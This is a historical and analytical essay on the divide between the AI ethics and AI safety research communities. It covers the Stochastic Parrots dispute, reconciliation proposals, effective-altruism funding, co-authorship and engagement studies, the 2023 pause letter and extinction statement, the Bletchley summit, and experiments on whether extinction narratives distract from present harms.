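Gebru went on to co-lead Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 she, the linguist Emily Bender and several others wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the environmental costs, biases and other risks of large language models. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She left that December. She said Google had fired her, and the company said it had accepted her resignation. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved files out of the company. The next month, FAccT published the paper and suspended Google as a sponsor.

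The dismissals also soured relations with AI safety, even though safety researchers had not fired anyone. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an essay that collects each camp's grievances in the hope of reconciling them, explains that companies that had fired people for raising ethical concerns often then invested heavily in alignment. To an ethics researcher, it could look as though the company had replaced its critics with people it liked better. The essay is evidence of resentment, but it does not measure how far trust fell, and its account is hard to check because it withholds some references to protect individuals.

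Distrust of technology companies might have been common ground, since people in both camps, according to the same essay, believe that these companies seldom take ethics seriously. But many people in the safety community worked for the companies, and Gebru wanted distance from the industry. In December 2021 she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute to do AI research outside it.

### Who used the "responsible AI" label

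"Responsible AI" was mostly a name that companies used for their own programmes and outside observers used for everyone. The safety organisations of this period did not adopt it for their cause. The clearest use by someone close to them is in a paper that Matthijs Maas, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote with Charlotte Stix. The paper describes a "responsible AI policy community" that contained both camps, a coalition Stix and Maas hoped to hold together. They also called it the "AI ethics and policy community" and the "ethical AI community", so "responsible AI" doesn't look like a carefully chosen brand.

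Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call "responsible AI" a "pragmatic umbrella term" for work on making AI safe, ethical and socially useful, but Roytburg and Miller list it as an ethics keyword. They score each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. A paper whose only keyword is "scalable oversight" scores 1 and counts as pure safety. Adding "responsible AI" to the abstract would lower the score to 0.5 and make the paper "mixed", although the research is the same.

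The umbrella term "responsible AI" had some appeal because people objected to every alternative. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* sets out the objections. The labels "near-term" and "long-term" make ethics researchers sound short-sighted and let the other side credit itself with foresight. "Ethics" is a strange name for only one camp when some of the most prominent moral philosophers working on AI are longtermists. "Safety", if it refers only to extinction, implies that discrimination does not endanger the people who suffer it. "Alignment" can be a euphemism for harms that deserve a blunter word. The essay does not object to "responsible AI" and uses it for the whole field. The term offends few people because it excludes nobody, but for the same reason legislators can learn very little from it about what its users want.

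### Proposals to bridge the gap

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, tried early on to reconcile the two sides in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Baum (2016) argued that people need not choose between working on present and future AI, because some actions taken now would help with both. He developed the idea in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), where he called the sides "presentists" and "futurists".

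Baum's presentists were a broader group than AI ethicists. They included Kate Crawford of Microsoft, who called fear of superintelligence a distraction from the racism and sexism that people were building into machine learning, and Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Baum proposed a new division between "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who develop it for its own sake. This would put Crawford and Bostrom on the same side. He asked presentists and futurists to work together on persuading more AI researchers to care about social effects, on technical methods that make any AI more beneficial, and on policy. Futurists would have had to give up more of their usual message, because Baum advised that it would often help to emphasise near-term AI, which interested researchers and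 officials more.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, called the divide a mistake in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They asked people worried about the long term to take current issues seriously, because present policies and collaborations could shape what happens later. They said people focused on current issues could use the long-termists' forecasting and contingency planning.

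In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" were making the quarrel worse by conflating four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain they are, and how extreme. One of their examples is an argument between Bostrom and the AI researcher Oren Etzioni. Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superintelligence soon, but Bostrom's case never depended on its coming soon. The labels also hide research that fits neither, such as work on whether the algorithms of 2020 could make inequality permanent, which concerns current technology and very long-term effects.

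They asked researchers on both sides to specify what they meant by the two terms, state the assumptions behind their priorities, and find out why other people's priorities differed. A year later, Stix and Maas put less weight on mutual understanding. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people who face an urgent practical problem but cannot settle a deep disagreement adopt a common rule for different reasons, without trying to reconcile those reasons. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one precedent.

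Stix and Maas suggested four areas for such agreements: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and protection against covert manipulation. On manipulation, for example, someone who wants privacy rules because companies already profit from watching people can support the same bill as someone who fears that a future generation could use AI to fix its values in place forever. Stix and Maas acknowledged that such an agreement may break down when AI changes, and that nobody will know in advance when that will happen. Acting early may also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy.

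Stix and Maas thought it was riskier to quarrel in public. In 2003 Eric Drexler, whose endorsement the Singularity Institute had used in support of Friendly AI, argued with the chemist Richard Smalley about what nanotechnology could do. Stix and Maas said the dispute reduced the field to a caricature. If the AI camps did the same, policymakers might come to see them as interest groups rather than experts.

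Ethics researchers heard about some of this. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, a digest from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarised Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper and called the split "a sore and contentious point". The digest's 2021 edition, *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)*, carried Stix and Maas's own summary of their proposal. But "societalist" did not catch on, and people went on saying "near-term" and "long-term". In November 2022 Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist who had recently joined OpenAI for a year, told an audience in Texas that the two communities "despise each other". Months earlier, he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing.

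Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, tells that story and gives a further reason to drop "long-term", which is that many experts had come to expect the decisive systems within ten years. He sympathizes mostly with safety, and he found that calls for the other side to keep quiet came overwhelmingly from ethics researchers. The grievances in *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* make the relationship look less one-sided. Safety people had, in effect, also told ethics researchers to be quiet by dismissing their concerns as dumb or as arguments about status.

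The proposals may have achieved so little for two reasons. Each had at least one author from a centre for existential or global catastrophic risk, so the invitations came largely from one side. The proposals also described the split mainly as a disagreement about timescales, evidence and priorities, whereas many of the grievances concerned money, jobs and respect. Some ethics researchers wanted safety advocates to admit that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the fear is justified. Neither Prunkl and Whittlestone's three requests nor Stix and Maas's four policy areas would have given them that admission.

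The direct manner of some safety people did not help relations either. According to the 2023 essay, they went to ethics conferences and asked researchers why they dismissed the risk of uncontrollable AI. They may have thought this was a normal way to talk, but the researchers felt interrogated.

### Longtermism, effective altruism and FTX

Baum's paper also explains why ethics researchers found the longtermist label so hard to accept. To them, it implied that the problems they worked on ranked near the bottom. Longtermists reason that if all lives count equally, future lives count too, and there could be far more of them than there are people alive today. AI's effect on the distant future therefore matters most. A system that might end civilisation deserves attention even if that outcome is improbable, while racial bias in American sentencing matters less unless it has lasting effects. Baum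 found it ironic that a principle of equality led to the neglect of racial bias.

People who expect dangerous AI systems within a decade can fear for those now alive without accepting longtermism. But longtermism and AI safety shared a funder, Open Philanthropy, which had already given millions to MIRI and OpenAI. Now called Coefficient Giving, it has put more than $205 million into AI since January 2024, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. It is also Transformer's main funder. According to the article, effective altruists account for only a small part of global health work but dominate AI safety, partly because they arrived early and public agencies showed little interest. Their donors also pay for much of the training of new alignment researchers.

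In 2022 a second large source of money appeared when the Future Fund began making grants. The fund was part of the foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who had pledged his fortune to effective altruist causes. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the fund closed. In a post on the movement's forum, *How could we have avoided this*, a member wrote that Bankman-Fried's wealth had been a very high proportion of the movement's total, and that members should have known anything that ruined him would be a catastrophe for them. One member had pointed out the risk to the movement's reputation six months earlier.

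Critics already objected to AI safety's dependence on one movement, and that movement was now associated with a fraud. Within weeks Gebru published an essay in *Wired* titled *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*. She and the philosopher Émile Torres later popularised the acronym TESCREAL, which groups effective altruism and longtermism with transhumanism, "Singularitarianism" and three other creeds. Many safety researchers thought this unfair because it treated distinct ideas as one. The acronym also linked them to the word "Singularity", which MIRI had given up when it sold its old name ten years earlier.

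FTX's collapse damaged effective altruism's reputation without ending the movement's role in AI safety. The loss of the Future Fund left safety groups with fewer large donors and more reason to rely on Open Philanthropy. Students also kept joining. *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (34th Street Magazine, 2026) describes the first general meeting of a revived effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania, whose members want to save humanity from AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after the bankruptcy, and interest in AI risk then rose for reasons unrelated to research funding, so nobody can say how AI safety would have fared if FTX had survived.

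### Ahmed's study of the safety community

In a 2024 *First Monday* paper, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, studied how the AI safety community sustains itself. They called it the "AI safety epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. In their account, people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into this community, and four activities keep it going: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

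Ahmed and colleagues open with an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence* in a university society, follows the forums, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. She then notices that the community behind her career is shaping how industry, universities and governments think about AI. They argue that because the community's members work in all these places, their ideas will keep reaching the public debate even when critics object.

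Ahmed and colleagues' study appeared in an issue of *First Monday* alongside other critical work. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), by the issue's editors, argues that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in print. Ahmed and colleagues' account of how safety ideas spread is convincing, but it does not show that AI safety is more closed than other fields. They chose not to examine AI ethics in any depth, and plenty of academic subjects have their own forums and careers advice. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that an equivalent study of AI ethics is largely lacking.

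The safety community hardly argued with the study. The few comments on its main forum were about how hard the abstract was to read, and one reader couldn't find the main point. Members have said more about the general charge of insularity, mostly arguing that the speed it allows outweighs its drawbacks. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said working with people he already knows is much easier than vetting strangers.

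Others in the community think the critics have a point. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual machine learning conferences, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Transformer also published a lawyer's view that the field's plans for having an impact appeal to one kind of mind. Those plans can follow the reasoning of a funder who wants a certain number of people to "convert" to full-time work on AI safety.

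### Counting the divide

Two later studies used published papers to measure the split. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 11,831 that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. In a test on papers of known type, the keywords matched 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers, but also many irrelevant ones. The researchers therefore used an AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts and discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. In a sample of 120, the model's decisions matched those of each of two human annotators more than 90% of the time.

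They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking those who had written together. Their figure of 83.1% of collaborations within one camp comes with two others: 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with ethics researchers. These figures imply that for every link between the camps there were about 2.8 links within safety and 2.1 within ethics:

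(2.8 + 2.1) / (2.8 + 2.1 + 1) ≈ 0.83

The calculation allows for only two groups, but 51% of those 4,564 authors counted as mixed because their papers matched keywords from both lists. Either leaving them out or assigning each of them to one side hides some of the crossover.

Roytburg and Miller's abstract also says that 5% of papers supply more than 85% of the links between the fields, but the detailed results are about authors. They paired safety authors with ethics authors and found the shortest chain of co-authors between each pair. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of these chains, and the top 1% lay on 58.0%. These figures are weak evidence that a few brokers hold a divided field together, because prolific authors connect everybody in a network of this kind. When the researchers shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random among the same authors, the top 5% still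 lay on 86.4% of the chains and the top 1% on 52.9%. The actual divide therefore adds less than two percentage points to the top 5%'s share.

The share of researchers linked by chains of co-authors is better evidence of separation. Within five steps, these chains connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. But they connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be linked to a given safety researcher than to a given colleague in ethics. At seven steps, the difference between cross-camp pairs and pairs within a camp was no longer statistically significant.

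Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh instead asked whether researchers in each field engage with the other field's ideas. Their ethics sample is everything from FAccT and AIES. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they gathered 1,780 safety papers, including preprints, from an earlier collection and the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A paper therefore counts as ethics because of where it appeared, but as safety because of its subject or who wrote it. Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper counts as ethics because it appeared at AIES, although Prunkl worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute.

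OpenAI's AI model GPT-6 Luna read each paper and scored it from 1 to 4 on two measures. "Engagement" is how directly the paper deals with the other field's positions, and "integration" is how far it combines the concerns of both fields. A score of 3 or 4 counts as high, and the papers fall into four categories according to whether they are high or low on each measure. The results exclude nineteen papers that had no full text online.

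| Category | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the total. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, while safety papers were more likely to bridge or coexist. 60% of safety papers never mentioned ethics, and 75% of ethics papers never mentioned safety. Most mentions of the other field were superficial.

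The term "disengagement" makes the result sound worse than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a low mark does not show that anyone refused. A paper on why image classifiers fail in fog would get two low marks because its topic is unrelated to the dispute. Without a comparison with another pair of neighbouring fields, it is also hard to tell whether 95.4% is high.

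The classifier is a further weakness. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked it by classifying 272 papers themselves. These were all 172 papers that the model had first placed in the three rare categories, and 100 of the disengaged ones. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they disagreed with the model, they read its reasons and changed their own labels if persuaded. Agreement then rose to 0.68 and 0.62, and the number of papers in the rare categories fell to 163. The higher figures are not an independent check, because the researchers had seen the model's reasons. The check also covered only 100 disengaged papers, so some bridging work may have gone unnoticed among the other 3,273.

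Among the 163 papers, about 31% of bridging papers and the same share of confronting papers dealt with normative and moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. Bridging authors take a safety method, such as training a model on human preferences, and ask whose preferences it should learn. Confronting authors doubt that anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target. None of the 91 bridging and confronting papers dealt with robustness against attack, which a fifth of disengaged papers covered. So ethics researchers most often engage safety researchers, whether they agree or disagree, on "alignment", a label that safety researchers had adopted partly to get away from a crowded one.

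Neither study can establish what effect the labels had, because neither compares the same researchers under different names. Roytburg and Miller rely on keywords, which can make a new vocabulary look like a new community. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave out funding and the web forums, and they accept that money and lobbying may be the main causes of confrontation. They also exclude "sociotechnical AI safety", a newer label for bringing social science into safety research. That label might have been their best evidence on whether a new name can bring the two fields together.

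### A shared association

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is the most ambitious attempt to bring both camps into one organization. Roytburg and Miller published their study in the association's conference proceedings in July 2026. They point out that even the association's call for papers tends to put safety, ethics and alignment into separate tracks.

For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) recruited mainly from the association's 2026 conference because, unlike FAccT and AIES, it draws a substantial number of technical safety researchers. Of the 93 people who answered their survey, 32 did technical work, 26 studied AI in its social setting, 25 worked on governance and 10 on moral questions. The technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than the others and tended to put less value on research with human subjects. The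 respondents were unpaid volunteers, mostly recruited through a conference with "Safe and Ethical" in its name, so the divide is probably wider among researchers who did not attend.

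## 2023: extinction warnings reach newspapers and governments

The quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics reached the newspapers in the spring of 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable successor to the model behind ChatGPT, on 14 March. Over the next eleven weeks, safety advocates published two warnings. The first asked AI companies to stop training larger models. The heads of the leading companies signed only the second, which warned of human extinction but did not ask companies to do anything.

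### The pause letter and the extinction statement

On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that the letter wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. OpenAI had written that independent review before training might be important "at some point", and the letter replied that this point had come. It asked whether people should let machines flood the world with propaganda, take all the jobs and eventually replace humans. It also called for audits, watermarks on AI-generated material and liability for harm, which many AI ethics researchers wanted too. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue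 and existing products could stay on the market.

The *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, followed on 30 May. Its single 22-word sentence places "the risk of extinction from AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The center said it wanted to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts took them seriously. In Benford and Snow's terms, the sentence is nearly all diagnosis, though it doesn't blame anyone for the risk.

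| | Pause letter, March | Extinction statement, May |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Propaganda, lost jobs, replacement by machines, loss of control | Extinction |
| Demand on companies | Stop training the largest models for six months | None |
| Demand on governments | A moratorium if companies refuse, plus audits and liability | Treat the risk as a global priority |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Did not sign | Signed |
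| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | Did not sign | Signed |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Did not sign | Signed |
| Mustafa Suleyman, head of Inflection AI | Did not sign | Signed |
| Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief | Did not sign | Signed |
| Emad Mostaque, head of Stability AI | Signed | Signed |

Many business people who did not run a leading laboratory supported the pause letter. According to Kahn (2023) in *Fortune*, its first 1,100 or so signatories included Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and a co-founder of Pinterest. The list grew quickly, and pranksters added false names, including Altman's. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* said that staff had confirmed every signature on the extinction statement by email or in person. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatures.

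Some signatories came from outside the usual safety circle, including Marian Croak, who ran Google's Center for Responsible AI; Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later co-wrote the study of how rarely the two research fields engage with each other; Congressman Ted Lieu; and climate campaigner Bill McKibben. Meta's leaders did not sign, and CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon or Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models.

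Company leaders seem to have objected much less to the word "extinction" than to a pause. The 2015 open letter had attracted company researchers with the milder phrase "robust and beneficial", whereas the advocates now used their most alarming label and gained more senior signatories. But the two texts of 2023 are a poor test of wording, because they had different sponsors and because Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google in early May to warn about AI freely. In any case, signing the May statement required as little of a company as signing the 2015 letter.

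### The "Stochastic Parrots" authors reply

The pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* as evidence, and on 31 March the paper's four listed authors, Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, objected. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported that they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, some of which, including watermarking, they had already proposed. They complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the recommendations and drew attention to imaginary digital minds.

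The Future of Life Institute and the DAIR Institute wanted some of the same remedies, and could in theory have formed a coalition on watermarking alone, but they disagreed about the source of the danger. The Future of Life Institute saw it in systems that nobody had built yet. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* located it in "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and called for regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions.

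Part of the obstacle was who had sent the letter. Axbom (2023), who writes about digital ethics, passed on a paragraph in which the four said the letter was no surprise from "a longtermist organization". They associated the institute with a future of enhanced posthumans, space colonies and trillions of digital people, none of which the letter mentioned. The institute had chosen its words for a general audience, but its critics judged the letter by the label they already attached to the institute.

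Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* described the Musk Foundation as a major donor to the institute. Mitchell, who had joined Hugging Face after Google, told Reuters that the letter set priorities that benefited the institute's supporters. She called ignoring present harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". She also raised the practical objection that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

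### Bletchley and the first safety institutes

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street on 24 May, before the extinction statement came out. His office listed "existential threats" among the subjects they discussed. The statement may have contributed to later events. In June Sunak announced a global summit on AI safety, and in September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement to the European Parliament.

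The summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "catastrophic" harm from frontier AI, a milder word than "extinction". The declaration also mentioned bias and privacy. The programme favoured the safety camp's concerns more than the declaration did. Three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and the fourth dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said they did not mean to belittle present harms, but thought other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle them.

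Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to Sunak calling it a missed opportunity. The Trades Union Congress, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter, and Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, signed it. The signatories objected that the summit was a closed event about remote "existential risks", with a strong presence from the companies building AI systems, and that workers sacked by an algorithm or borrowers profiled by postcode would have no say.

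The complaint about access was partly fair. The guest list included two critics of the industry, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini had founded, as well as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute. But the critics had little influence over the agenda. The letter also shows that the existential-risk agenda had united a broad coalition against it, including the kind of unions that safety advocates would later seek as allies.

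Britain used the summit to launch its AI Safety Institute. The body had begun in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million, and became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. Those names described the kind of AI its staff would examine, whereas the name it adopted in November committed it to a purpose, described with the disputed word "safety". It dropped that word from its name in 2025.

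The American government announced its own AI Safety Institute the same week, inside NIST, the federal standards agency. Paul Christiano, who had renamed his blog "AI Alignment", became its head of AI safety in 2024. Within about a year, safety advocates had gone from lobbying governments to working in them. Neither institute could stop a company from releasing a model. The British government also kept its March promise to avoid "heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation", which The Philadelphia Inquirer had noted in its explanation of the pause letter, and passed no AI law.

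In London for the summit, Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, tried to widen the meaning of "existential". She asked whether it was not existential for an old man when a faulty algorithm threw him off his health plan. She was applying the safety camp's strongest word to the victims the other camp was concerned about, but neither camp adopted her usage. Under Bostrom's definition, even the total ruin of one person could not count as an existential risk.

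President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October, did more to bring the two agendas together. It required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and share the results of safety tests. It also instructed agencies to act against AI discrimination in housing, public benefits and criminal justice, and to protect workers and privacy. Buolamwini praised its breadth. The order resembled the "incompletely theorized agreement" that Stix and Maas had recommended two years earlier. However, an executive order needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it, as Donald Trump did in January 2025.

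### Who paid the advisers in Congress

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in *Politico* that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI advisers in Washington. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed fellows in federal agencies, think tanks and congressional offices, including those of senators leading work on AI legislation. Critics worried that the fellows would steer legislators towards focusing on distant catastrophes and adopting licensing rules that only large companies could afford. They also pointed to conflicts of interest, such as the investment in Anthropic by Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports Open Philanthropy.

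Horizon answered that it supplied expertise Congress lacked and did not push a policy agenda. Open Philanthropy likewise presented the programme as independent. A funder can still influence advice by supporting people who already share its priorities. But working in an office gave a fellow access, which doesn't show that the fellow changed a bill, and Congress passed no general AI law that year.

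In December, *Politico* reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were also helping to fund a separate group of AI fellows in the Senate, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Paying fellows' salaries may have drawn attention to the companies' priorities as well as the safety donors'.

### Counting danger in the news

How much newspapers covered extinction in these months depends on what one counts. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months after. They gathered 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites in the United States, Britain and India, and used a program to label the situations described in the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, such as someone giving a warning or something being at risk. Linguists call these situations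 "semantic frames", which are much narrower than the frames that campaigners build.

Danger-related frames rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of all the frames in these sentences. The share of articles containing at least one rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Both changes are modest beside the growth in coverage, from 132 articles a month to 842. Multiplying the two gives a rough number of articles a month with some mention of danger:

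before: 132 × 0.377 ≈ 50

after: 842 × 0.448 ≈ 377

If the share had stayed at 37.7%, the second figure would still have been about 317, so readers saw more alarm mainly because there was more coverage of AI.

Ryazanov and colleagues also had two people read 400 of the danger sentences. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before ChatGPT and about two thirds of those from after. Much of the increase came from specific misuses such as fraud and abuse. Vague threats, with no account of what AI might do, roughly doubled, to 28% by one person's count and 30.5% by the other's. Some of those may refer to extinction, but the researchers didn't count it separately. The sample also ends on 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement.

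*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) also measured coverage of existential risk, using 42,853 English-language articles on AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised the harms that each article described and sorted them into categories. Of the 16,312 articles that reported any harm, 50.6% covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, 32.9% covered legal and rights-related risks such as privacy and discrimination, and 7.24%, or about 1,180 articles, covered existential risk. Those 1,180 articles were under 3% of the full sample.

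Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1% of their articles against 6.8%. Europe and the Middle East had the highest regional share, 9.0%, and Africa the lowest. These percentages are rough because they rely on GPT-4o's coding, which matched the human coders' poorly across all categories, with an F1 score of 0.60 (1 is perfect). Allaham and colleagues therefore kept only the six categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70% of the relevant harms. Averaging over 34 months could also hide a burst of extinction stories in the spring of 2023.

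The same team used different categories in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which covers 12,385 articles from six countries. Its category "AI system safety, failures and limitations" includes both extinction and chatbots that give unreliable answers. The category accounted for 20.0% of American articles, but that figure doesn't measure how often newspapers discussed extinction. The paper's examples suggest a political difference, with left-leaning American outlets writing about ChatGPT's weak guardrails and right-leaning ones about losing control of civilisation.

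More surprisingly, discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning American outlets, compared with 24.9% from left-leaning ones. The right-leaning outlets complained that chatbots favoured leftists or that Google's image generator portrayed America's founders as people of colour, while the left-leaning ones wrote about mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour and a pregnant woman whom police arrested because of a faulty face match. An advocate who promises to fight "AI bias" could please both audiences as long as neither asks which kind of bias the advocate means.

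In Sweden, few people argued in public about long-term risk. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, read 74 opinion articles about AI from leading newspapers, up to October 2023. Eleven argued mainly about long-term risk, 31 about short-term risk and 32 about neither. No politician, NGO or academic computer scientist in the sample wrote about long-term risk, and a single mathematician wrote four of the eleven articles. The category includes hypothetical dangers that fall short of extinction, so fewer than eleven may have been about extinction itself. One of the researchers had co-written an article in the sample, arguing that scaremongering about AI hides the real problems, and she left a colleague to classify it.

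### The distraction argument

That opinion piece appeared in February 2023, before the pause letter, and its argument was widespread by the summer. In June, *Nature* published an editorial called "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Some legislators agreed. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a British House of Lords committee believed exaggerated fears about human survival must not distract policymakers, although the committee did not rule out catastrophe.

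*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* turns the argument into explicit premises:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment. It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they advocate self-regulation. It leads companies to steer public discussion towards future risks. And it leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI.
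2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

The paper concludes that talk of existential risk does distract from present harms. For each effect, it examines whether the effect exists, whether such talk caused it, and whether it would take attention from those harms.

Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew almost eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this growth than extinction warnings are, and may well explain the warnings too. Executives have a strong voice in AI policy, but large companies have that in most industries. The claim about companies' own messages holds up least well in the paper, which points out that Google apologised for its image generator's errors instead of changing the subject to the future. Politicians also addressed more immediate harms. Biden's order dealt with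 fraud, bias and lost jobs, and California's governor signed laws on deepfakes.

The second premise depends on attention being fixed, so that one risk can gain it only if another loses it. The paper argues that total attention to AI can grow, but accepts that some choices involve a trade-off. For example, a regulator worried about discrimination might spend money removing biased material from training data, which would do little against a system that escapes human control.

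These replies are strong against the argument in its most sweeping form, but weaker against a critic who claims only one of the four effects or says that the distraction was partial. Some of the evidence also doesn't count against the argument. The paper cites a complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators as evidence that the company wanted to suppress all discussion of harm, but a company could silence its staff and still talk publicly about the distant future. One of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer.

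*Big bang, low bar*, a philosophical reply to *Nature*, argues that the bigger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. This principle supports talking about extinction even if doing so has drawbacks, but it doesn't establish how large those drawbacks are, which is the part researchers can measure.

### Testing readers' concern

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group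 read nothing. To keep differences in style from affecting the result, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If extinction stories distract people from present harms, those who read them should have rated these harms lower than the control group did.

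| Rating after extinction headlines, compared with no headlines | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale 1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | −0.42, borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |

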